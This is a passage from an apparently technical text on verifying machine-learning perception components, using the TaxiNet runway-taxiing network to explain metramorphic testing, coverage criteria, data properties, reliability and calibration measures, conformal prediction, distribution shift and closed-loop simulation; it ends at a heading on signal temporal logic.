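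Metamorphic testing checks whether the output changes as it should when the input changes in a known way. A metamorphic relation states the expected change. For example, if a simulated aircraft moves one metre to the right and keeps its heading, the position estimate should rise by one metre, whatever the true position is. Metamorphic relations are relational properties like those in the previous section, but the tester checks them on selected pairs of inputs rather than proving them for all pairs.

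The table applies three relations to two faulty networks, one that always outputs zero and one whose estimate is always 4 metres too high.

| Change | Expected effect on the position estimate | Network that outputs zero | Network that is 4 metres too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly brighter image | None | Passes | Passes |
| Aircraft 1 metre further right | Rises by 1 metre | Fails | Passes |
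| Aircraft turned to face the other way, with the nose wheel on the same spot | Changes sign | Passes | Fails |

The last relation holds because left and right swap when the aircraft turns around. If the nose wheel is 1 metre to the right of the line, the second faulty network outputs 5 metres. After the turn the true value is −1 metre, so the network outputs 3 metres when the relation requires −5. The tester doesn't need to know the true position and could run this test with a real aircraft. However, the test misses an error that is towards the same physical side of the runway in both directions, such as one caused by a row of shadows, because that error also changes sign when the aircraft turns.

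A relation can itself be wrong. For example, a test might flip the picture from left to right and expect the estimate to change sign. TaxiNet's camera is on the right wing, so the flipped picture shows the view from a camera on the left wing, and a network that works well for its own camera could fail the test. Artificial changes can also make the images unrealistic. Marijan and Gotlieb report this problem with DeepTest, a tool that blurs and rescales road images and changes their contrast.

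If labelling is possible but expensive, the tester can start with the images that seem most likely to be misclassified. DeepGini, a method described by Marijan and Gotlieb, prioritises images for which a classifier's class probabilities are nearly equal, so the tester reaches confident mistakes last. The classifier probably makes more errors on the first images than on typical ones, so its error rate on them is not an estimate of its error rate in use.

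### Covering requirements and operating conditions

Nobody can test every image, so testers use coverage criteria to identify what their tests have missed. They can measure coverage of the requirements, the operating conditions and data, or the network's internal structure.

Requirements coverage is the share of requirements that at least one test exercises. It reveals untested requirements, such as what the component must do when a camera frame is missing. It doesn't measure how thoroughly the tests examine each requirement. One altered image counts as a test of "robust to small pixel changes", so a team could reach 100% coverage with little work.

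Coverage of the ODD is the share of operating conditions that appear in the tests. Suppose TaxiNet's ODD has five surfaces, four types of weather and three light levels, which make 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations. If each combination needs a separate taxi run, the team may not be able to do all 60. Pairwise testing, the simplest form of combinatorial testing, only requires every pair of values to occur together in at least one test. There are 20 pairs of surface and weather, and each run covers exactly one of them, so the team needs at least 20 runs. The plan below uses exactly 20, and each cell shows the light level for one run.

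| Surface | Clear | Overcast | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New asphalt | Morning | Noon | Evening | Morning |
| Worn asphalt | Noon | Evening | Morning | Noon |
| Smooth concrete | Evening | Morning | Noon | Evening |
| Grooved concrete | Morning | Noon | Evening | Morning |
| Patched surface | Noon | Evening | Morning | Noon |

Every row and column contains all three light levels, so the 20 runs also cover the 15 pairs of surface and light and the 12 pairs of weather and light, for a total of 47 pairs.

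The plan never runs the other 40 combinations, so it can miss a fault that needs three conditions at once. For example, low evening sun in a clear sky might reflect off new asphalt and make the centreline invisible. The plan includes each pair of these conditions but never all three together. It tests new asphalt on a clear morning, new asphalt on a rainy evening, and smooth concrete on a clear evening. All three runs can succeed without revealing the fault. Covering every triple would require all 60 runs in this example.

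Pairwise coverage reduces the number of tests by much more when there are more factors. Ten factors with three levels each make 59,049 combinations, but any two of those factors have only nine pairs of levels. Pairwise coverage still leaves out anything that nobody listed as a factor, such as skid marks, and it counts all rain as the same.

### Properties of the data

Similar questions apply to a data set collected in advance. The table lists the data properties from Ashmore and colleagues, representativeness from Agogino and colleagues, and independence from the training data. The checks in the third column are adapted to TaxiNet.

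| Property | Meaning | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | Conditions occur in the same proportions as in operation | Compare the shares of hours, weather and positions with those in taxiing records |
| Relevant | The data match the task and the intended operating domain | Trace where the images came from; remove those from other camera positions |
| Complete | The data include suitable values and combinations of conditions | Plot the distribution of each condition; search for empty regions; count the pairs covered |
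| Accurate | Measurements and labels are correct | Measure a sample again with a different instrument; have a second person label it |
| Independent of the training set | No test image repeats or nearly repeats a training image | Assign whole taxi runs or days to one set or the other; search for near-duplicates |

Plotting each condition separately is not enough to show that the data are complete. Suppose the data contain positions up to 6 metres from the line and headings up to 20 degrees either way. Both plots may look complete even though no image shows an aircraft 5 metres to the right and pointing further right, because the pilots who collected the data always steered back towards the line. Ashmore and colleagues recommend searching for such large empty rectangles in the input space. If an operational input falls in the middle of one, the system should generally be able to detect that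 the model has no training data there.

The same survey distinguishes the operational domain from the failure domain, which contains inputs caused by faults elsewhere in the system. A fly on the camera lens belongs to the operational domain and a cracked lens to the failure domain. The images to collect for the failure domain depend on the system's architecture. If the camera has a self-test that blocks its pictures when the lens cracks, the network may never receive such an image.

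A data set can also lose its relevance through leakage, when it contains information that will be unavailable when the component is in use. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of patient identifiers with distinctive values for people who already have a diagnosis. A surprisingly strong correlation between one input and the answer is a warning sign, but they still list detecting leakage as an open problem.

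For video, the independence of the training and test sets depends on how the developers divide the images. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second moves only half a metre between frames if the camera records ten frames per second. If the developers assign frames at random, most test images will have a near-copy in the training set, and the network can do well on the test by memorising the runway. They should assign whole runs, and preferably whole days, to one set or the other before creating any altered copies.

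### Coverage inside the network

Structural coverage comes from ordinary software testing, where a line of code that no test runs may contain an undiscovered bug. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold *t* in at least one test. For a test set *T*, with *a*ₙ(*x*) as the output of neuron *n* on input *x*, this is

NC(*T*) = (number of neurons with *a*ₙ(*x*) > *t* for some *x* in *T*) / (number of neurons)

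*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares it to statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests run.

DeepGauge, a later set of criteria, includes the finer *k*-multisection neuron coverage. The tester records each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data and divides this range into *k* equal sections:

KMNC(*T*) = (number of sections that some test reaches) / (*k* × number of neurons)

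Suppose a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 10 during training, and three tests produce 1.5, 3.2 and 3.6. With a threshold of 2, neuron coverage counts this neuron as covered. If the training range is divided into *k* = 10 equal sections, the tests reach only two of them. DeepGauge also has a boundary criterion, which measures whether tests produce outputs outside the training range, here below 0 or above 10.

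Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is the criterion that DO-178C requires for the most critical aviation software. For a decision such as "on the ground and brakes released", the tests must show that each of the two conditions can change the outcome on its own. Sign-sign coverage transfers this idea to networks. The sign of a neuron's value before its ReLU replaces the condition, and the sign of a neuron in the next layer replaces the decision. Two tests cover the pair (*a*, *b*) if *a* changes sign between them, no other neuron in its layer does, and *b* also changes sign. For example, let

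*b* = ReLU(*a*₁) + ReLU(*a*₂) − 1

| Test | *a*₁ | *a*₂ | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Tests 1 and 2 cover (*a*₁, *b*), and tests 2 and 3 cover (*a*₂, *b*). In a layer with thousands of neurons, two ordinary images will hardly ever differ in the sign of a single neuron, so a tool has to construct suitable inputs. Measuring this coverage also takes a lot of computation because the tool compares tests in pairs, and 5,000 tests make about 12.5 million pairs.

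### Whether structural coverage predicts fault finding

*DeepXplore* argued that neuron coverage measures how thorough tests are much better than the share of Python code the tests run. A full set of 10,000 handwritten digits reached neuron coverage of only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on three networks, so more tests seemed useful. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached almost 100% neuron coverage.

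Neuron coverage depends heavily on the network and the threshold. In *Antidote or Placebo?* (October 2026), Ren, Song and colleagues found that on classification tasks, raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 with the same tests lowered average neuron coverage from 100% to 83% for the language model BERT and from 97% to 37% for Llama-2. A requirement of "90% neuron coverage" is therefore meaningless if it doesn't specify a threshold, since a developer could meet it by choosing a low one.

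Early critics also doubted the reported success at finding faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the tools found errors because they searched for adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause a wrong answer), and that high coverage probably contributed little. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the link directly by adding a term to existing attack algorithms that rewarded activating more neurons, then comparing the resulting test sets. Raising coverage generally produced test sets that detected fewer defects, contained images that were less natural, and had a more lopsided distribution of predicted classes.

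Ren and colleagues tested whether coverage rises with errors or only with new inputs. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They used these to make a set of noisy texts that left the model's answer unchanged and an equally large set of adversarial texts that changed it. Then they measured how much adding each set to the original texts raised coverage. The table shows some of the results for Llama-type and GPT-type models, in percentage points.

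| Criterion | Rise from harmless noise | Rise from adversarial texts |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| *k*-multisection, *k* = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |

Nearly all of the rise in the last two rows also occurs with harmless noise. The average difference across 33 combinations of criterion and model type is 0.32 percentage points in the abstract, 0.28 in the text, and about 0.23 when calculated from the paper's table. All three figures are tiny, so the inconsistency doesn't affect the conclusion. Many of the individual differences are statistically significant, so the criteria respond to errors, but too weakly to help a tester. Using coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more adversarial examples, a gain the paper reports as 4.56% in one place and 3.35% in another.

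Neural Coverage (NLC), a newer criterion that Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids thresholds by measuring how widely neurons' outputs vary, including how they vary together. However, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower NLC. If two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the suite still includes the first two tests.

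NLC's developers responded by ignoring any test that lowers the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. In the example, running the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 first gives a final value of 62.5, and running them last gives 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real image sets 20 times, the lowest value was up to 10.42% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

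### What defenders of structural coverage reply

One reply is that coverage measures the variety of a test set and shouldn't be expected to count faults. Kim and colleagues, who criticize NLC but not coverage in general, point out that a few tests of extreme cases can find many faults and still have low coverage. They also object to using adversarial examples as the only kind of fault. They suggest mutation testing instead, which rates a test set by how many deliberately faulty networks, called mutants, it detects. A tool creates each mutant by inserting mistakes into the training code, data or settings and then training the network.

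In an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, an ordinary test set detected 44 of 101 mutants, and images with small adversarial changes that left the predictions intact detected 46. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that such images make a weaker test set. The difference of two mutants doesn't support that assumption, though it is also poor evidence that the images make a stronger one.

Ren and colleagues found some support for the claim about variety. On classification tasks, coverage ranked varied test sets above repetitive ones in 26 of 33 cases, and sets with two classes above sets with one class in 30 of 33. However, the repetitive sets consisted of many noisy copies of a few texts, and Kim and colleagues dispute that such sets always produce less varied neuron outputs. They found that noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images produced almost the same pattern of neuron outputs as a full test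 set, while the pattern for copies of 100 similar images differed from that of the full set almost 200 times as much. This objection does not apply to the result on classes, but a developer can check class balance more easily by counting labels.

Other defenders want to change what the criteria count. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, count only the neurons that matter most to the network's decisions and use them to assess how varied a test set is in meaning. Ren and colleagues left this criterion out because its method of finding important neurons is often impractical, so their negative results don't apply to it. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) measure which combinations of image features the tests include, without using the tested network's neurons. A separate network learns the short list of features. According to Kim and colleagues,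 this measure correlates strongly with fault detection. It resembles the pairwise plan for surfaces and weather, except that nobody has to think of the factors in advance, though the learned features may have no obvious meaning.

Structural coverage is also less useful for neural networks than for aviation software, and better criteria may not change that. Engineers can use an unexecuted line of code to find a missing test or requirement, but they can't use an inactive neuron this way because single neurons don't trace back to requirements. Coverage of the ODD is therefore the better basis for an acceptance criterion for TaxiNet. Structural coverage can still suggest that a new batch of images adds little to the old one.

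### When the component is a vision-language model

TaxiNet outputs numbers, so the tester can calculate an error by subtraction. A vision-language model takes an image and a written instruction and replies in text, so the oracle has to compare text. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-4o, GPT-4.5-preview and the open model LLaVA on 1,000 street images. The instruction restricts the reply to a list of names from a fixed set, such as "car", "pedestrian" and "traffic light red", with each name repeated once per object. A program then compares the list with human annotators' labels, allowing for synonyms. The instruction is part of the tested component, and a different wording could change the results.

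Hallucination usually means that a model invents something. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues define it more broadly as any difference between the model's list *L* and the correct list *G*, including objects that the model overlooks:

*H* = |*L* \ *G*| + |*G* \ *L*|

rate = *H* / |*G* ∪ *L*|

Here *L* \ *G* contains the invented objects and *G* \ *L* contains the overlooked ones, with repeated names counted separately. Suppose a street contains two cars, a pedestrian and a red light, and the model lists a car, a pedestrian and a truck. One object is invented and two are overlooked, so *H* = 3. The combined list has five objects, so the rate is 3/5, or 60%.

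| Result | LLaVA | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a completely correct list | 7.8% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Average hallucination rate | 73.3% | 50.8% | 41.0% |
| Invented objects | 1,418 | 154 | 252 |
| Overlooked objects | 2,862 | 2,123 | 1,591 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are not a guide to current models, but the test method still applies. GPT-4.5-preview did better than GPT-4o on the single rate but invented more objects. Overlooking an object and inventing one do different harm, so a property catalogue should list them separately. The lists also contain no positions, so if a model overlooks a car on the left and invents one on the right, its list is still correct and the image counts as a perfect match.

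Some of the earlier checks are harder or impossible for such models. Outsiders cannot read the neurons of the two GPT models, so they cannot measure structural coverage. They also don't know the training data, so they can't establish that the test images, which come from the public nuScenes collection, are independent of it. The images cover only a narrow part of the ODD, since all were taken by a front camera in Boston in daytime, without bad weather. The labels are less certain than the reported perfect agreement suggests, because each annotator labelled half of the images and then checked the other's half. A reviewer may accept labels they would not have chosen.

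A fixed TaxiNet network gives the same estimate for the same image, apart from rounding, but a vision-language model may answer the same question differently each time. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues used this variation for a check that needs no labels and could run during driving. LLaVA described each image five times, and GPT-4o judged whether the other four replies supported the first. Of the 62 first replies that passed, 57 were correct.

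According to the same results, the check also rejected 633 correct replies, which would make 690 correct replies in total. The main results give LLaVA only 78 completely correct lists in 1,000. Until this discrepancy is explained, the share of correct replies that the check discards is unknown. Slow responses are another obstacle. The models took about six seconds to respond, and an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second travels 30 metres in that time.

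## Accuracy, reliability and calibration

The hallucination rates for vision-language models are averages over 1,000 labelled images. Such an average measures accuracy on a test set, but people often read it as a measure of reliability and calibration too. Reliability is the probability of working without failure over a stated number of uses, under a stated pattern of use. Calibration is how closely the confidence a model reports matches how often it is right.

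A component can be accurate, reliable or calibrated without having the other two properties. For example, three versions of TaxiNet could classify each image only as "left" or "right" of the centreline. Each version reports the same confidence for every image, and the requirement allows at most one wrong answer in 1,000.

| Network | Accuracy on test set | Accuracy in use | Reported confidence | What it has |
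|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning-tested | 99% | 90% | 99% | High test accuracy |
| Fog-tested | 80% | 99.95% | 80% | Reliability |
| Hesitant | 70% | 70% | 70% | Calibration |

The developers tested the first network only on morning images, 99% of which it classifies correctly. It classifies only 69% of afternoon images correctly, and these make up 30% of its use, so its accuracy in operation is 0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 69% = 90%. Half of the fog-tested network's test images show fog, and it classifies only 60% of those correctly, but fog appears in just one operational image in 1,000. This network meets the requirement, although its confidence is far too low. The hesitant network's confidence matches its accuracy on average but is the same for every image, so users can't use it to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

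Reliability also depends on the number of uses. If each use of a component fails independently with probability *p*, the component completes *n* uses without failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The fog-tested network makes one error in 2,000 images, so its chance of classifying 1,000 images in a row correctly is about 61%.

### The generalisation gap

A network usually does better on the images it learned from than on new ones. The generalisation gap is the difference:

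gap = (expected error rate in use) − (error rate on training data)

Developers can't observe the first term directly, so they estimate it from the error rate on labelled test images not used in training. The table shows the result for four image classifiers from *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021). Adversarial training means training on images altered to cause errors.

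| Data and training method | Training error | Test error | Estimated gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ordinary | 0.51% | 2.35% | 1.84 |
| Handwritten digits, adversarial | 1.73% | 2.12% | 0.39 |
| Small photographs, ordinary | 1.90% | 8.54% | 6.64 |
| Small photographs, adversarial | 0.13% | 16.28% | 16.15 |

A large gap between training error and test error is a sign that the network has memorised its training examples. However, a network that guesses at random has almost no gap, so a small gap does not show that a network is good. An acceptance criterion should therefore limit the test error, and developers can use the gap to diagnose what went wrong.

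The estimate has a sampling error of roughly √(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*) for an error rate *e* on *n* independent images. A measured error rate of 2% on 1,000 images is compatible with a true rate between about 1.1% and 2.9%. The estimate also becomes too optimistic if the team compares fifty versions on the same test images and keeps the best, so Agogino and colleagues keep the test data separate from the data developers use for tuning.

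All of this assumes that the test images come from the same distribution as the images in use. Software engineers call the distribution of inputs in use the operational profile. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, build it into their definition of a classifier's generalisation error:

*G* = Σₓ [1 if the network's answer for *x* is wrong, otherwise 0] × Op(*x*)

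where Op(*x*) is the probability that *x* is the next input. They point out that this equals the probability of failure on demand, the reliability measure in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. Accuracy and reliability per use therefore coincide if the test set follows the operational profile, and only then.

Bensalem and colleagues split *G* into estimation error, approximation error and Bayes error. Better training can reduce the estimation error, and a better network architecture can reduce the approximation error. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve, and it is above zero when the same input can have different correct answers. Their formula assumes one correct answer per input, which would make the Bayes error zero, so this part needs a slightly more general definition. For TaxiNet, thick fog could produce the same grey image at two different positions.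 Training could not fix this, but a second sensor might.

### How many failure-free tests a claim needs

Suppose a developer wants to claim that the failure probability per use is below *p*, and every test so far has succeeded. A component whose failure probability is exactly *p* passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and a worse one passes even less often. For 95% confidence, this chance of passing undeservedly must be at most 5%:

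(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Claimed failure probability | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.00 million | about 4.61 million |

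Each tenfold improvement in the claim requires about ten times as many tests. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) gives an example that needs 4.61 million hours of testing, or about 526 years on one machine. This matches the last entry in the table if each test lasts an hour.

The 95% describes the test procedure, not the probability that this particular component is good enough, which would also depend on what the developer believed before testing. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) uses Laplace's rule of succession, which treats all failure probabilities as equally plausible before testing and estimates 1/(2 + *t*) after *t* successful tests. After 2,995 successes, the estimate is about 1 in 3,000. This is lower than the confidence calculation's upper limit of 1 in 1,000 because it is an average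 over the plausible values.

A single failure invalidates the calculation. A plan that tolerates one failure needs about 4,740 tests to support the same claim, and the developer has to choose the plan in advance. Repairing the network and testing again is risky if the team ignores the earlier attempts. If 14 successive versions all have a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, there is a 51% chance that at least one passes all 2,995 tests.

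The tests must also be independent. A five-minute taxi run at ten frames per second produces 3,000 images, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the run is much closer to one test than to 3,000. If each run counts as one test, and conditions vary between runs as they do in operation, 2,995 tests take about 250 hours. That is possible but expensive with an aircraft, and easy in a simulator.

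### When the tests do not follow the pattern of use

Let TaxiNet fail on 0.01% of uses in the morning and 2% in the afternoon, and let 30% of its use be in the afternoon. Its failure probability is

0.7 × 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.0061

or about six times the limit of 1 in 1,000. If the team runs all 2,995 tests in the morning, the network passes every one of them with a probability of 74%. The calculation is correct for mornings, but the claim is about all uses.

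A smaller mismatch still allows a usable claim. Suppose 10% of the tests take place in the afternoon instead of 30%. The tests then under-represent afternoons by a factor of three and over-represent mornings, so the failure probability in use is at most three times that in testing. The 2,995 successes therefore support a claim that the failure probability in use is at most 3 in 1,000. This bound holds only if the afternoon tests are typical of afternoons, and no factor can compensate for a condition that the tests leave out.

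### Weighting each region by its use

Testing at random also spends most of its effort on common inputs. Dong and colleagues instead divide the input space into small cells and combine two numbers for each: the probability Opᵢ that an input in use falls into cell *i*, and the probability λᵢ that the classifier gets a random input from that cell wrong. The probability of misclassification per random input is then

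λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ λᵢ

With three large regions in place of thousands of cells, the calculation might look like this:

| Region | Share of use | Failure rate inside | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Overcast | 0.09 | 0.010 | 0.0009 |
| Fog | 0.01 | 0.200 | 0.0020 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0038 |

Fog makes up 1% of use but accounts for more than half of the failures, so the network's performance in fog is the obvious thing to improve.

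The assessor first chooses cells smaller than the distance between differently labelled examples, so that each cell should have one correct label. Kernel density estimation then smooths the recorded inputs into a continuous distribution, which gives each cell's share of use. Next, the assessor samples points in each cell and counts the errors. This is a probabilistic form of local robustness, except that it compares the answers with the correct label. Finally, the assessor weights each cell's error rate by its share of use and adds the results to get λ and an upper confidence bound.

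Dong and colleagues state seven assumptions. The right-hand column adds ways in which they can fail, several of which they discuss themselves.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Inputs with different labels are a minimum distance apart, and existing data reveal this distance | New data contain closer pairs |
| The data set follows the operational profile | Developers often balance training data between classes |
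| All inputs in a cell have the same label | The cells are too large |
| The classifier beats random guessing in every cell | The network is consistently wrong in some region |
| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Real variation, such as lighting, follows another pattern |
| The estimates for the cells are independent | Neighbouring cells depend on the same data |
| For images, the choice of cells is the main source of uncertainty | The estimated profile is itself badly wrong |

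The assumption about random guessing matters because many cells contain no recorded data. In those cells, the method takes the majority of the network's own answers as the correct label, so if the network is wrong everywhere in a cell, the method records no errors.

The results on three artificial data sets, each consisting of points in a square, suggest that this does happen.

| Data set | Test error | Estimated λ | 97.5% upper bound |
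|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

If the test points follow the operational profile, the test error and λ estimate the same quantity. For the sparse data they differ by a factor of almost ten, and the test error lies above the narrow upper bound on λ. Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the robustness of these networks, but a robust network can still give wrong answers. The disagreement is largest where the data are sparse, as one would expect if wrong answers in empty cells are not counted. The bound covers only the uncertainty that remains if all the assumptions hold.

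Images have too many dimensions for a complete grid of cells. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to between 8 and 16 numbers, estimate the operational profile in this smaller space, and evaluate a random sample of small neighbourhoods around the images, weighting each neighbourhood by its estimated density. This appears to count the profile twice. If 80 of 100 images come from a common condition with a 1% failure rate and 20 from a rarer one with a 10% rate, the plain average is already the correct 2.8%. Weighting each common image by 0.8 and each rarer one by 0.2 lowers the estimate to 1.5%. The extra weights make sense only if the sampled images do not already follow the operational profile.

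The case studies are more useful for comparing networks than for absolute figures. For a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises objects such as pipes and oil barrels, adversarial training lowered the estimated probability of misclassification. For a real ground robot that recognises five traffic signs, adversarial training reduced the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81 and, according to the estimates, may have made the robot less reliable. A developer who measured only robustness would have missed this. To apply the method to TaxiNet, one could count an error of more than 3 metres as a misclassification.

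### Measuring calibration

A classifier's confidence is useful to the rest of the system only if it means what it appears to mean. Of all the answers with a confidence of 0.9, about 90% should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts *N* predictions into bins *B*₁, …, *B*_M by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

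ECE = Σₘ (|*B*ₘ| / *N*) × |accuracy(*B*ₘ) − confidence(*B*ₘ)|

Take 100 predictions in two bins:

| Predictions | Confidence | Accuracy | Difference | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08. The network is overconfident in the upper bin and slightly underconfident in the lower one, but a reader cannot tell this from the ECE alone.

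The ECE depends on the choice of bins. With all 100 predictions in one bin, the average confidence is 0.78 and the accuracy 0.74, so the ECE falls to 0.04 although the network is the same. If the accuracy of the lower group were 0.75, the errors would cancel and the single bin would give an ECE of 0, compared with 0.12 for two bins. Very narrow bins can instead make the ECE too high. A perfectly calibrated network that always reports 0.9 has an expected ECE of 0.18 if each bin contains one prediction, because each answer is either right (a difference of 0.1) or wrong (a difference of 0.9).

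Even well-chosen bins can combine different operating conditions. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.9, 80 in clear weather and 20 in fog. If 95% of the clear-weather predictions and 70% of the fog predictions are correct, 90 are correct in total and the ECE is 0, yet the network is badly overconfident in fog. For a safety argument, the tester should calculate the ECE separately for each important condition and report the bins and the number of predictions in each.

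Besides the ECE, the draft of 42119-3 lists three other calibration error measures among its abbreviations:

- maximum calibration error (MCE), the largest difference in any bin, which is 0.10 in the first example
- static calibration error (SCE), which applies fixed bins to each class separately and averages the results
- adaptive calibration error (ACE), which also treats classes separately but chooses bins with equal numbers of predictions.

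The same ISO/IEC draft defines a "calibration measure" as a ratio of confidence to accuracy, which does not fit the four errors well because they come from differences. A ratio over all predictions also allows errors to cancel. In the example where the lower group's accuracy is 0.75, the ratio is 1, the value for perfect calibration.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

TaxiNet outputs a distance without a confidence. Conformal prediction can add an interval around each estimate, whatever network produced it. In its simplest form, the developer sets aside *n* labelled images that played no part in training, measures the absolute error on each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a coverage of 1 − α, the half-width *q* of the interval is the error at position

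*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 images and a coverage of 90%, *k* is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 1.2 metres, every future estimate receives an interval of ±1.2 metres.

If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The error therefore has at least a 90% probability of being among the lowest 90, in which case the interval contains the true position. This argument assumes only exchangeability, which means that the order of the images carries no information, so it holds even if the network is inaccurate or its errors do not follow a bell curve.

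The guarantee is narrower than it may sound:

- It is an average over conditions. If 80% of images are clear and 20% foggy, coverage of 97.5% in clear weather and 60% in fog gives exactly 90% overall.
- It is also an average over possible sets of calibration images. With 99 images, the coverage that a particular set achieves typically varies by about 3 percentage points around 90%.
- It doesn't limit the width. A poor network might receive intervals of ±6 metres, which would be valid but useless for a 3-metre requirement.
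- It covers one new image, not every image in a taxi run. Frames in a run resemble each other, so the misses can occur together.

High coverage also requires a lot of data. For 99.9% coverage, the developer needs at least 999 images, and with exactly 999 the half-width is the largest error among them.

### Distribution shift

If the inputs in use change after the evaluation, the evaluation no longer supports any of the figures in this section. Sometimes only the mix of conditions changes. In the conformal example, if fog rises from 20% to 50% of images, coverage falls from 90% to about 79%, although the network behaves as before in each condition. The developer can correct for this by reweighting existing results, and Dong and colleagues note that estimating a new operational profile does not require manual labels. A new camera or a resurfaced runway is harder to correct for, because the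 failure rates within each condition may change, and measuring that change requires new labelled data.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, try to measure whether a guarantee made for one environment still applies in a new one. They record how often a perception system makes errors of each size in the first environment and put confidence intervals around these frequencies. A model checker then computes the lowest probability of success that the intervals allow. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that its error frequencies lie within the original intervals.

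In one experiment, a simulated agent steers towards a target using noisy estimates of the target's position. The model checker guaranteed a success rate of at least 58.4%. The team then added a constant offset to the estimates:

| Offset | Observed success rate | Confidence that the old model still applies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0 |
| 2.70 | 17.6% | 0 |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0 |

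The guarantee was conservative in the original environment but false in the shifted ones, and the check detected the failure every time. However, the shifts tested were severe, since their offsets were 2.45 or more and the agent succeeds by coming within 2 units of the target. Peper and colleagues left out smaller offsets because they could not conclusively classify them as inside or outside the model, but a gradual change in light or lens quality would start with small shifts. The reported confidence is a median over small regions of the state space, so it can be high even if the new environment fits the model badly in almost half of them. The median is the wrong summary if those regions include the edge of the runway. The check requires the true states as well as the estimates, so an airport would have to measure aircraft positions independently to use it.

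Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a network alone can achieve the required guarantee, and they propose running a monitor beside it. The monitor groups recorded inputs into boxes according to whether the network handled them well, then accepts a new decision only if it resembles the good cases. Statistics for each box could limit the error rate among accepted decisions, but Bensalem and colleagues leave deriving the combined guarantee to future work. The catalogue entry should also give the share of inputs the monitor accepts, just as an entry for robustness above a confidence threshold should give the share of inputs above that threshold.

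## Properties checked in simulation

An error rate measures how many estimates are wrong, but the path of a taxiing aircraft also depends heavily on their order. Suppose the camera takes ten frames per second and TaxiNet's position estimate is off by 10 metres in a single frame. The aircraft moves half a metre before the next estimate, so even if it points 10 degrees away from the centreline, it drifts less than 9 centimetres sideways, and it steers back once the estimates are correct again. An error of 1.6 metres in every frame is worse, because the aircraft settles 1.6 metres from the centreline. According to Fremont and colleagues, Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

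Recorded images can't show this difference, because the next image doesn't depend on the network's last estimate. In a simulator it does, because each steering command moves the aircraft before the simulator draws the next image.

The object to check is then a trajectory, which gives the aircraft's state at every moment of a run. If the runway ends 8 metres from the centreline, "never leave the runway" becomes a property of a trajectory of length *T*:

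G[0,*T*] (abs(cte) ≤ 8)

where cte is the cross-track error. A single moment beyond 8 metres violates it. The same network can satisfy the property with one controller and violate it with another, so the property belongs to the closed loop.

### Signal temporal logic

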